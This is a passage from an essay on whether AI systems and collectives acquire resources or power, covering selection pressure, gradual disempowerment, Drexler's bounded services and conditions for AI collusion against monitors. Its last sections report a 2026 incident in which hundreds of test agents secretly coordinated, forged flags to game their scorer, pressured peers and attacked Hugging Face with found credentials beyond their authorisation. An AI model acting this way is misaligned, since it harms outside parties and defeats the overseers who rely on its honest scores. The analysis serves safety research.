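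He thinks making each AI system care about human survival would help, but society would also need to reduce the competitive pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, likewise recommends looking at the structure of a market more than at individual firms, such as whether it has monopolies, how regulation works, and whether unions exist.

### What would aligned systems prevent?

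Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the story in the discussion below the essay. Critch had written that each company's objective could "loosely be described" as maximising production, and Christiano asked why a company would have that objective if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He agreed that competition leads firms to produce and save a great deal, but said an aligned firm could be just as automated and efficient, trade in the same network, and still give its shareholders the proceeds when they asked. He argued that people lose the benefit only if something in the system values production for its own sake. That could be an individual AI system, which would be an ordinary alignment failure, or a new agent spread across the firms, which Critch hadn't described.

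Critch answered with a more detailed case. A board of directors meets its automated chief executive regularly to check that the directors approve of its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Other companies' boards do the same. Each board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Each company drifts away from what people want, even though its system follows instructions throughout.

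Christiano called that system misaligned. He wrote that keeping an owner satisfied with each decision while moving further from what the owner really wants is a paradigm example of the problem. He also considered a system misaligned if it took someone's property, could act quickly only without daily checks, and then refused to return the property.

Critch and Christiano disagree about what can go wrong when an owner tells an aligned system to hurry. Critch thinks alignment comes in degrees and owners under pressure will knowingly give some of it up, so aligned systems don't prevent the outcome unless the owners can also make agreements with each other. Christiano thinks a well-aligned system can act without supervision and still return control and resources on request, so aligning individual systems well would prevent most of the harm, though not the accumulation that both of them expect.

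They also disagree about how much of a disadvantage it is to keep human values while competing. Christiano thought the disadvantage was very small. He estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99% of income and one person reinvests only 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. In the simplest model, where the growth rate is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by only about 31%, which strengthens his point. In terms of the replicator equation, he thought the difference in growth was too small to matter for a very long time. Critch agreed that supporting people would be a small disadvantage in the long run, but he expected entities that care only about power to have a much larger advantage early on.

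Critch also suggested that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves could. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so selection would remove firms that cooperated this way. Critch answered that firms would still make deals that benefited both sides.

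Another participant argued that a few large governments could force a slowdown, and that aligned advisers would warn them in time. Critch was less confident. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more societies gradually giving up control over their technology this century until humanity went extinct, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single system.

Christiano's objection seems right about the story as Critch first told it, where the companies' "true objectives" are opaque results of training that differ from what their owners want. The revised case avoids that problem but relies on people deciding to stop supervising, which is a less impersonal process than promised in the essay. But Christiano's answer depends on developers achieving a demanding kind of alignment, and he excluded the case where achieving it is hard.

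### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from companies to states and culture. It argues that even without a sudden leap or an overtly hostile system, incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence over the institutions they depend on until the loss became permanent. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to represent its citizens than one that needs their labour. It may also have more influence over what they read and believe, which would make it harder for them to resist together. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, identifies the main driver as machines that outcompete people in almost every role, and adds that "gradual" could still mean a few years.

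Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. In a discussion of their paper, one of them explained that institutions develop and deploy most AI, and that institutions serve people less faithfully than they appear to. Institutions have served people as well as they have partly because they needed people to run them.

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why politicians wouldn't win elections by promising to stop a process that was starving voters. Another critic expects AI systems to be aligned well enough to make gross deception easy to prevent, and thinks power is more likely to become concentrated in a few people than everyone is to be disempowered. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) examines the assumption, shared by gradual disempowerment and similar scenarios,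 that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled while institutions still needed many workers, those workers would keep some of their bargaining power.

It is hard to explain why people who own a lot of shares would lose influence, since an aligned company would go on paying them. The loss is easier to explain for people who own none, because their influence comes largely from their work and their votes. The paper's mechanism therefore better supports the prediction that some people will lose influence than the prediction that everyone will.

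Selection also supports the paper's argument less than it supports Critch's. There are only about 200 states, they seldom disappear, and they don't copy themselves the way a supplier copies software. The claim about taxes could hold even if no state outgrew its rivals, because it depends on the incentives of people in government, who can notice what is happening and object.

### What companies and markets already accumulate

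Human markets offer a partial test of these arguments because they have accumulated capital for centuries without anyone planning the total. Individual companies do plan, so a company that buys up its rivals is more like Omohundro's chess robot than an example of accumulation without an aim. The market's size and how it is divided are closer to being unplanned.

Wealth can become concentrated without selection for anything. Suppose 1,024 equal firms each double or halve every year on the toss of a coin. After ten years, about one of them should have doubled every time. That firm would hold around 11% of the market, up from less than 0.1%, despite being no better than the others. So a concentrated market isn't evidence that its winners sought power, or even had a useful trait. If their lead came from luck, copies of the winners would do no better than copies of any other firm.

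Competition limits what companies can accumulate. Rivals copy a profitable method and cut their prices until the profit shrinks, and a firm that hoards idle assets has to cover their cost. Owners can withdraw their money, and firms that run out of money go bankrupt. The law also limits accumulation. In 1911, the United States Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which dominated American oil refining. Taxes can also alter growth rates directly. In the replicator example, taxing the faster type about 4.8% of its holdings per cycle would cancel its advantage and keep it at 1%. Christiano made a similar point against Critch, that taxes already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the gap in saving would move the other way.

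Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can also make a technology safer. Passengers care about safety, investigators study every accident, and regulators set standards. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the expensive settlements that followed helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power became safer too, despite early predictions that commercial pressure would erode its standards. In both cases, people who could reject the product had good reasons to care about the harm.

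This restraint is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Flying became much safer for passengers over decades when the industry's total carbon emissions rose. Critch's production web similarly escapes legal limits because it harms people without raising the prices they pay. The harm from agents renting computing time looks more like emissions than crashes, because a manager who buys an agent learns how it affects the firm's profits but not how the computing time it rents affects everyone else.

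Selection would also be stronger among automated companies than among human ones. A successful human firm can't easily reproduce its staff and habits in another city, whereas a supplier can run an exact copy of an AI system anywhere. Human companies also depend on employees, who can resign, strike or report a crime, and on customers, who need wages to buy things. AI systems reduce the need for employees, and automated firms that mostly traded with each other would need fewer human customers too. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has more uses and is less well understood, but they see no reason for these differences to produce a survival instinct. Resources can accumulate without one, so the record of human companies is reassuring mainly where buyers and regulators can see the harm and stop it before the next round of copying.

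### Is this still instrumental convergence?

The selection argument and the arguments of Bostrom and Omohundro reach similar conclusions, and both start from the idea that some means help achieve many different goals. Bostrom and Omohundro then rely on an agent to pursue those means. In the selection argument, systems that happen to have more of them do better by the standards of many different buyers, so buyers keep those systems. A dairy wants profit and a bus operator wants few breakdowns, but both may end up with agents that use more computing.

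Selection therefore replaces the step that Thorstad attacks, from resources being useful to a system to the system pursuing them. It doesn't require a system to plan, care about distant consequences or overcome its scruples. Drexler calls this kind of tendency, which arises from local incentives without any agent planning it, a "tropism". Boudry considers selection better supported than instrumental convergence, because biologists have seen selection produce selfish and aggressive creatures, while instrumental convergence relies on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related.

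But selection supports a weaker prediction about resistance to shutdown than planning does. Suppose the operator of the computing market installs a new kind of off switch. A capable planner that wanted to stay on could work out its purpose and try to avoid it before anyone used it. A population shaped by selection would have only the traits that helped in the past, so the first use of the switch would probably work on most of it. If a few systems happened to survive and something kept copying them, later versions would be harder to switch off. Where people control the copying, they can decline to copy the survivors.

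The two mechanisms can also combine. If agents that plan ahead and seek out computing time earn higher profits, managers will buy them for the profits, and selection will fill the market with such agents. Raising the price of computing would then give some of them a reason to look for computing time they don't have to pay for.

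## Does dividing the work into bounded services remove the pressure?

An agent looks for free computing time only if it expects the extra hours to be useful. Drexler argues that most useful AI systems never need to expect this. If a system's job ends before extra resources could help, and nothing that happens afterwards counts toward its goal, it has no reason to collect them, however intelligent it is.

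Drexler's 2019 report develops this into a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). One system translates, another designs engines, and others develop new systems on request. Together they could do whatever people want from a general AI, including the research that improves AI, so that research doesn't require a single agent that rewrites itself. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defines a service in his summary of the report as a system that delivers limited results on some task, with limited resources and in a limited time.

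### What a deadline takes away

Bostrom wrote that his convergent goals serve "a wide range" of final goals. Drexler argues that this range includes only goals of indefinite scope and duration. His example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. Surviving until next year would not help it translate that sentence. Trying to survive would waste computing power, so developers who optimise the system for speed and cost also discourage such attempts.

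A task with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, pointed out that playing the best possible game of chess could be a reason to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The goal concerns one game, but "best possible" puts no limit on the effort. A bounded version of the task would be to choose a good move within five minutes on one computer.

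Even a real deadline leaves some room for acquiring resources. For example, an agent with a job to do on one machine could first spend two hours getting a second machine, which would let it work twice as fast.

| Length of the job on one machine | Time if the agent first gets a second machine |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.5 hours |
| 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 100 hours | 52 hours |

All three jobs are bounded, but the agent still has a reason to get the second machine for the longest one. Shah allows for this when he writes that a service won't have convergent subgoals unless they help with the task before it ends. So the bound limits how much an agent has reason to acquire, but less tightly for longer jobs.

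Drexler adds the condition that the system's objective should assign costs to the resources it uses and to its side effects. In the 100-hour job, the second machine saves 48 hours. If each hour of delay costs the client $10 and the machine costs $600, an agent that counts both costs won't use it. But if the agent could use a stranger's machine for free, only the cost assigned to side effects would give it a reason not to.

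Drexler thinks practical tasks are naturally bounded, or that developers can readily make them so. Providing a service is a separate task from developing the system that provides it. Consulting users, choosing and configuring a system, supplying it with resources, checking its quality and upgrading it are also separate tasks, and each has to be finished without undue cost or delay. He also uses Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, to argue that a very intelligent system can have a bounded goal. The thesis shows that such systems are possible, but not that people will choose to build them.

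Sometimes a short time limit makes a system worse at its job. Suppose the dairy asks its pricing agent to set next week's prices and judges it on that week's profit alone. A price rise would bring in an extra $500 that week but drive away customers worth $100 a week for the following ten weeks. The agent raises the price, and the dairy ends up $500 worse off. The managers could judge the agent on a whole quarter's profit, but that would give it more use for things that bring benefits slowly, such as a larger reserve of computing time. Or they could keep the weekly task and subtract the estimated value of lost customers from the agent's score. The second option is closer to what Drexler has in mind, but somebody has to think of each delayed effect and estimate its value.

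### Why a set of services need not be one agent

Even if each service is harmless, the services together might behave like one powerful agent. Drexler writes that people discussing AI safety widely assumed that a system of rational agents could or should be modelled as a single agent, but he calls the case for this assumption "extraordinarily weak".

One of Drexler's reasons is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rationality require very little. A system that does nothing satisfies them, and so does one that acts only once. Showing that every service is rational therefore reveals little about what each one pursues, and it doesn't establish that the whole set maximises anything. He also argues that there is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities, which is the problem the dairy's agents had when they scored a long contract.

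Rational agents can also reach an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. Drexler points out that their client can benefit from this lack of cooperation, for example when two systems compete for the same job or one looks for faults in the other's proposals.

Drexler's more fundamental objection is that someone dealing with several agents can choose to talk to one of them and not to its competitor. The dairy, for example, could ask a rival supplier's agent to check its purchasing agent's orders. A model that treats the two agents as one leaves out that option, so he concludes that single-agent and multi-agent models differ in structure.

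This is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. The one-agent model of an actor-critic system also leaves out the critic, yet it still predicts how the pair responds to a change in the reward. So a one-agent model is incomplete when people can deal with a group's members separately, but the group may still act like one agent as long as nobody does so. Access also depends on ownership, since the dairy's managers can question their own three agents but not the printing works' agents.

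### The five goals as tropisms

Drexler expects the convergent goals to arise even in an economy of services, as tropisms of the system as a whole. In biology, a tropism is growth in response to a stimulus, as when a shoot bends towards the light without planning to. He discusses all five goals Bostrom lists.

| Goal | Bostrom's agent | Drexler's economy of services |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stays in existence because it can then do more for its final goal | Most systems avoid destroying themselves, and people keep software that is useful and doesn't disrupt its own operation |
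| Goal-content integrity | Keeps its present goals from changing | Security services protect software from corruption, but also make it possible to upgrade or replace it |
| Cognitive enhancement | Becomes more intelligent to reason better | Researchers and AI tools produce more capable systems through limited projects, mostly separate from the use of those systems |
| Technological perfection | Seeks more efficient ways to get what it values | Competition improves hardware and software through many loosely connected projects |
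| Resource acquisition | Gathers whatever could serve its goal | Systems acquire resources by providing valuable services, or by theft or fraud |

Bostrom's agent and Drexler's services differ most on goal-content integrity. Bostrom's agent has a reason to resist its developers if they try to change its goals. A security service like those Drexler describes would keep intruders out and let the developers in, so the software would be protected without being hard to correct. They also differ on self-preservation, because a service generally survives by being useful to people who could scrap it, though Drexler mentions missiles as an exception.

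The two versions are much closer on resource acquisition. Systems that take resources by fraud can impose the same losses on their victims as an agent that planned to accumulate resources. Whether fraud is profitable depends largely on the chance of being caught, and dividing the work into short tasks doesn't obviously change that chance.

Drexler notes that people and organisations in the global economy already pursue all five goals, and he calls the economy a "prototypical diffuse intelligent system". Bounded tasks remove an agent's reason to plan for an increase in the group's total computing use, but the total can still increase. Each of the nine agents renting computing time could have a weekly assignment and no interest in the week after, yet managers could keep renewing the ones that use more computing, as in the selection argument. The total might still go from 900 hours to 1,800.

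### From tropism to "will"

Drexler thinks the resemblance between a tropism and a will invites a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold claim as if they had defended it. Here the modest claim is that a society full of AI services will tend to gather resources and improve its technology, and the bold claim is that such a society has the properties of a wilful, rational agent. Drexler accepts that it can be useful to think of an economy as having a will, provided that nobody mistakes the comparison for an equivalence.

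He also finds it circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent in order to pursue convergent goals, because only something that was already an agent could act for that reason.

The circularity objection is fair against anyone who predicts from a rising total that the economy will resist being switched off. But some of the arguments for concern don't rely on that claim. Critch's automated companies, for example, become impossible to shut down even though the group as a whole has no will. The objection also doesn't apply when the members have their own reasons to unite, as John and David did in the pizza example. Their contract made them behave more like one agent even though they weren't one beforehand.

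Drexler himself writes that the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviours "must be a real concern". Evolution produced powerful agents, including people, from much simpler ancestors, and he sees no sharp line between a rational agent and a system whose reactions were shaped by blind evolution. He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, so researchers would gain experience with many failures, whereas in the classic story an unprepared humanity suddenly faces one powerful agent. He recommends studying how to design stable, transparent services, and studying agent behaviour so that designers know what to avoid.

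Drexler considers people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals a particularly difficult problem. He imagines somebody giving a system internet access and training it to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. If the accounts stood to gain from a fall in a company's shares, the system could profit by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The single-agent argument applies to this system, however carefully other developers have divided up their own work.

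### What makes collusion easier or harder

A set of services might also become more unified through collusion. Drexler considers a case in which people put questions to several highly capable systems and use some of them to check the others' answers. The systems might agree to deceive the people asking, and he lists conditions that make this easier or harder.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
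|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Collusion works even if some systems refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, or opposed objectives |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions that all can observe | Made once, with most actions hidden |
| Common knowledge | All know that these conditions hold, and know that the others know | Much of the relevant situation is not common knowledge |

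Drexler argues that the conditions that hinder collusion are also good engineering. Developers can have several different systems propose answers, which improves the best answer. Different critics can look for errors, and any one of them can expose a deception. Developers can also use fixed copies that keep no memory between problems, and give each copy only the information its task requires.

The diversity of critics matters as much as their number. Suppose a deceptive answer gets through only if every critic stays silent, and each critic independently stays silent 90% of the time. The deception succeeds about 35% of the time with ten critics and about 0.5% of the time with fifty. If all fifty are copies of one model that always respond alike, the deception succeeds 90% of the time, the same as with one critic.

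The market for computing time does less well on this list. It has only nine agents, which bid repeatedly and all see the price. An agreement to bid less would lower the price even if one or two of them ignored it. Different suppliers built the agents, which helps, but those suppliers may have used the same underlying model. Drexler describes a system that someone designs to resist collusion, and nobody designs this group of nine. Preventing collusion also wouldn't stop separate local incentives from raising the total, because that requires no agreement.

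Drexler writes that fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose. This argument, like the later proof about groups of fixed policies, is hard to apply to language models, because a model with frozen weights can still negotiate if its input includes messages from the other agent. The protection therefore depends on restricting what each copy can read and remember, and developers weaken it whenever they connect agents through a chat channel or a shared file.

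### A bounded planner with a dangerous plan

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, raised a different objection in the discussion below Shah's summary. Suppose somebody asks a planning service for a plan to cure cancer, and the service stops running as soon as it delivers the plan. Dai asked why this would prevent it from producing a plan that causes human extinction and deceives anyone who might object. He was imagining that somebody in a hurry had removed the features that make plans suitable for people and connected the planner directly to machines that would carry them out, so nobody would have a chance to read the plan and reject it.

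Shah answered that the convergent goals in this case would be "one level up", in the plan and not in the service that wrote it. He thought this made the problem easier, though he admitted he couldn't really say why. He suggested that users could ask for a task to be done pragmatically and not literally. He also suggested that people would find and fix such faults more often, because a plan is easier to inspect than a motive inside a system.

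The answer works if somebody reads the plan, but Dai's objection still shows that limiting how long a planner runs doesn't limit what its plan will do to the world. Drexler's other conditions cover part of the gap. A planner that counted unintended effects against a plan would avoid one that killed people, if its developers had represented those effects well enough. For this purpose, Drexler proposes models that predict human approval and disapproval, along with competing systems that criticise each plan. These proposals are sensible, but safety then depends on them as well as on the bounded task. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a 2019 essay, reports that it was hard to model clearly how CAIS would handle the cancer example.

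Dai also asked why nobody would assemble services into artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning one agent with broad abilities, as soon as they could. Shah thought Drexler would reply that such an agent wouldn't be much more capable than existing services, so it couldn't easily take over. Dai found this hard to reconcile with the part of Drexler's report on how people could use highly capable services to prepare defences before AGI arrives. Ordinary policing should be enough if AGI has no great advantage, whereas special preparation would require a delay before anyone builds it.

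One reason Shah gave for expecting a delay was that the techniques of the time produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and it was unclear how to use them to build a long-term planner. Dai replied that it was also unclear how to build many of the services in Drexler's model, and saw no reason why the breakthrough needed for AGI should come last. They agreed that this was an important crux, and Shah conceded that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everybody.

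Even without AGI, dangerous services might arrive before protective ones. Dai doubted that narrow systems could predict how disruptive a new technology would be, since there are few past examples to learn from and new situations may differ from them. A system general enough to predict this well might come only after other systems had produced dangerous technologies. Shah agreed. So even if "comprehensive" services are safe once all of them exist, the period before then may be dangerous.

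### The pressure to build agents anyway

Drexler expects optimisation to favour specialised systems, because a system optimised for one task has no resources to spare for abilities that the task doesn't need. A bus built to carry many passengers, for example, can't match a racing car's speed. In *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, compares specialised machines with the human body. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun as separate machines.

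Alexander still expected pressure to build agents eventually. As he understood Drexler, a service built with current methods could make paperclip production perhaps 10% more efficient by learning from past attempts, but couldn't go far beyond them. The agent Bostrom imagined could find entirely new strategies, so somebody would want one. Alexander wrote that Drexler disagreed, for reasons Alexander said he didn't understand. He also asked whether agency can be separated from thinking. People decide where to look, which book to read and whose advice to get, and a system that makes such choices for itself may at some point outperform systems that don't.

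*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes a similar case. A system that can act on its own conclusions has an economic advantage over a tool that only gives advice. The ability to choose actions also helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to collect and how long to spend on a problem.

Shah had a related doubt, based on the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained on a whole task had overtaken systems assembled from separate parts. He therefore expected services to come first and a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

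In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo considered Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions. Ngo broadly agreed that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single general system did. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge on something like one goal-directed agent, and that Drexler's model might describe the early stage of AI development better than the dangerous stage.

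These replies raise different worries about a non-unified collective. If Gwern and Shah are right, companies will replace many of their services with agents, and the collective will contain more members to which the single-agent argument applies. The dairy might run one agent in place of three, but that agent would still compete with the bus operator's. If Ngo is right, the collective will become more unified, and the argument may eventually apply to it as a whole.

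Competition could produce either result. *Drexler on AI Risk* describes military AI as especially risky. Military goals are harder to specify than the value of an investment portfolio, but reasonable proxies probably exist, and each side has a strong incentive to get ahead. A general who expects the enemy's system to act within seconds may not want critics to review each plan.

Developers may be able to resist the pressure by building systems that care only about immediate results. In the comments on Alexander's review, one reader suggested that trading systems that keep learning from live markets might be the first services to become agents. Another, who was researching the question for a PhD, replied that feedback from the world doesn't automatically give a system a reason to influence the world to get better feedback later. The second reader took seriously the possibility that agency might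 emerge by accident, but called it a hypothesis.

### Have the tasks stayed bounded?

A single large language model can now translate a letter, plan a route and write software, contrary to Drexler's 2019 expectation that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Developers specialise such models through further training, instructions and the tools they connect, so the limits now often come from the model's assignment rather than from missing abilities. Unlike a system that can only translate, a general model with a brokerage account might start trading shares if something in a document it was translating led it to do so.

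In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler maintains that the main idea fits the direction of AI development. He says that systems made of several components have become dominant, and he describes "agentic" workflows as organising task-focused behaviour, not autonomously pursuing goals. He accepts that analyses of instrumental convergence are often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but denies that high capability brings such goals. He thinks they depend on how people design systems and structure tasks.

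Drexler compares a safe arrangement to the way institutions carry out large projects. Competing AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and others monitor the results. He writes that optimising such a task means minimising resource use, and that AI systems can be easier to keep within bounds than staff with their own ambitions. He still considers reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the developers didn't intend), deceptive systems and human misuse real risks, but regards them as problems of engineering and governance.

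This argument better supports the claim that safe organisation is possible than the claim that it is common. A company can run its agents as bounded services, but it can also give one agent a budget and tell it to increase sales. The essay reports that workflows have stayed focused on tasks, but gives no count of how many have done so.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent targets of AI systems. He writes that current systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything. That is a good reason not to expect a chatbot to develop a survival instinct between conversations. It is less relevant to an agent with standing orders, such as one told to check the price of computing power every day and rent some whenever it is low, because that agent keeps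 acting without being asked again.

Drexler could describe the standing order as a long series of bounded tasks, one for each day. Whether that description is accurate depends on what carries over from one day to the next. If each day's copy starts afresh and its score covers only that day, a copy that buys a reserve of computing time in January gains nothing from having it in February. If the agent keeps its notes and credit, it can still benefit in December from what it bought in January. Drexler points out that memory is a distinct component of digital systems, so designers can separate performing a task from learning across tasks. But the owners of a pricing agent may not want it to forget every evening what its customers bought.

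Shah noticed this weakness in 2019. Drexler had stressed in his report that a trained system can run without learning any more. Shah replied that the usual worry is about systems that learn or plan while they are running, and that a trained system with access to external memory could do this. A language-model agent that writes a plan to a file and returns to it later fits that description. Such an agent may still have a bounded task, but its owner has to check its objective, deadline, budget and memory to find out.

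### The same picture, seen as a danger

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, which suggests that general abilities might first appear in a group of coordinating agents with complementary skills, even though no agent in the group has general abilities alone. Drexler describes a similar collection of systems and argues that its breadth reduces the incentive to build one all-purpose agent. The DeepMind researchers see it as a source of danger, because developers who test one agent at a time could miss the arrival of AGI.

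Suppose the printing works' purchasing agent can hire other agents. One is good at finding weaknesses in software, another writes persuasive messages, and a third moves money between accounts. Each has passed safety tests for its own specialty, and each accepts a small job with a clear end. The purchasing agent could still combine their work into a fraud that none of them could have carried out alone or would have recognised.

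This doesn't contradict Drexler, who warned that combinations of services could implement any complex agent behaviour. The two views differ more in what they assume about the connections between services. In the CAIS model, as Shah describes it, services interact through clearly defined channels, so a monitor can see which other services a system is using and notice if the combination looks strange. That requires somebody who can see the channels. A firm that builds its own services can record which ones are used together, but in the printing works' case the three hired agents may belong to three different companies, each of which sees only the job its own agent accepted.

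## What have groups of AI agents been observed to do?

Until recently, the evidence on groups of AI agents was mostly about what they could do together, with little about their goals. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give at least one case study for every kind of risk they discuss except "emergent agency", where a collective has capabilities or goals that its members lack. Their closest example is a swarm of simple termite-inspired robots that builds large structures with no central control. They knew of no case of collective agency that involved advanced agents, such as those built on large language models, or that posed an obvious risk.

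Hammond and colleagues also use termites to separate capabilities from goals. A single termite may be unable to build a mound that its colony builds easily. It may also not help to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, although that goal predicts much of what the colony does. Hammond and colleagues ascribe goals only where doing so helps with prediction, much as Jørgensen and colleagues do in their test for group agency. In their imagined example, moderation bots on a social network each filter unwanted posts or increase engagement, and together push users' political views in one direction. They suggest that seeking power or staying in operation could be useful to a collective even if it were useless to each member, for instance because the agents had come to rely on one another. They call the whole discussion speculative. They also distinguish emergent behaviour from mere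 accumulation, so the rise to 1,800 hours in the market for computing time wouldn't count as emergent by itself.

The evidence on capabilities is better. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to get language models to write vulnerable code. Individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the experimenters divided the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The experimenters chose the goal and assigned the work, so the result is evidence of what the pair can do but not of whether the pair has a goal.

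### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

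On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that it could leave notes on the server all the agents used to install software, and it posted a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By July 13, according to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been on this message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

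The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped its records would show them how to fool an automatic scorer. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version didn't check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

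METR had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reason or reasons each agent gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
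| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The main reason for taking part in the attack was to learn about the scorer for roughly 60 of the agents, and to find solutions or records for roughly 30. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasons, but some of the agents in the attack also ran on that model, and METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. METR also warns that such analysis may make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

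### Where the shared aim came from

No agent's task mentioned Hugging Face, so the idea of attacking it must have come from somewhere else.

Part of the explanation is that the agents were similar and faced similar problems. About 95% were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks before the incident. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with several days to spend on a task it can't solve has a reason to look for a way around the scorer, whether or not other agents exist.

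Agents also developed the same habits independently. When the main message board began, another had been running on the same server for about five hours, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes separately, about five hours apart. OpenAI had accidentally wiped an earlier board on July 6, when it rebuilt the server after an outage, and agents had new ones within days. Critch's robust processes behave like this, continuing no matter who carries out the steps. But training is at least part of the reason here. According to OpenAI, the internal model had trained during a period when agents were already leaving each other notes. Unauthorised communication became more frequent over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI believes the habit generalised from exercises in which agents were supposed to work together.

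The agents' messages to each other explain the target and timing of the attack better than their shared training does. On July 9, the agent that founded the board asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, because it had found a dataset there that it couldn't open. Another agent found credentials the next day. Early on July 11, that same agent discovered a way to read files it wasn't authorized to see, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Hundreds of agents abandoned other projects. One of them noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but justified continuing on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

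OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover those systems. Another agent told it to go ahead, and set a six-minute deadline. But agents could think of using Hugging Face without a message board. In May, OpenAI reports, an agent in a training run had used a stranger's exposed credential to search the site for a missing file. The messages probably spread and synchronised a tendency that many of the agents already had.

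### Did the group have a goal of its own?

OpenAI writes that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing access, information and credentials that might be useful to the collective. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". A collective can act in that sense without being an agent, just as a crowd can break down a door.

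We can describe the group either as about 700 agents that each try to pass their own task and are willing to help each other, or as one large agent trying to beat the scorer. Both descriptions predict most of what happened, since the same discovery would help every agent. Their predictions differ only when an agent has to give up its own chance of passing so that others can learn something.

METR found a number of such cases. Agents ran experiments on themselves that could crash their own runs, or ended their runs early to send back information about the scorer. A coordinating agent appointed others as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget left worried that it was making a poor trade, but agreed after others urged it on. Another promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and then apparently went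 through with it after a recruiter held it to its promise. But the agent that had first proposed one type of experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

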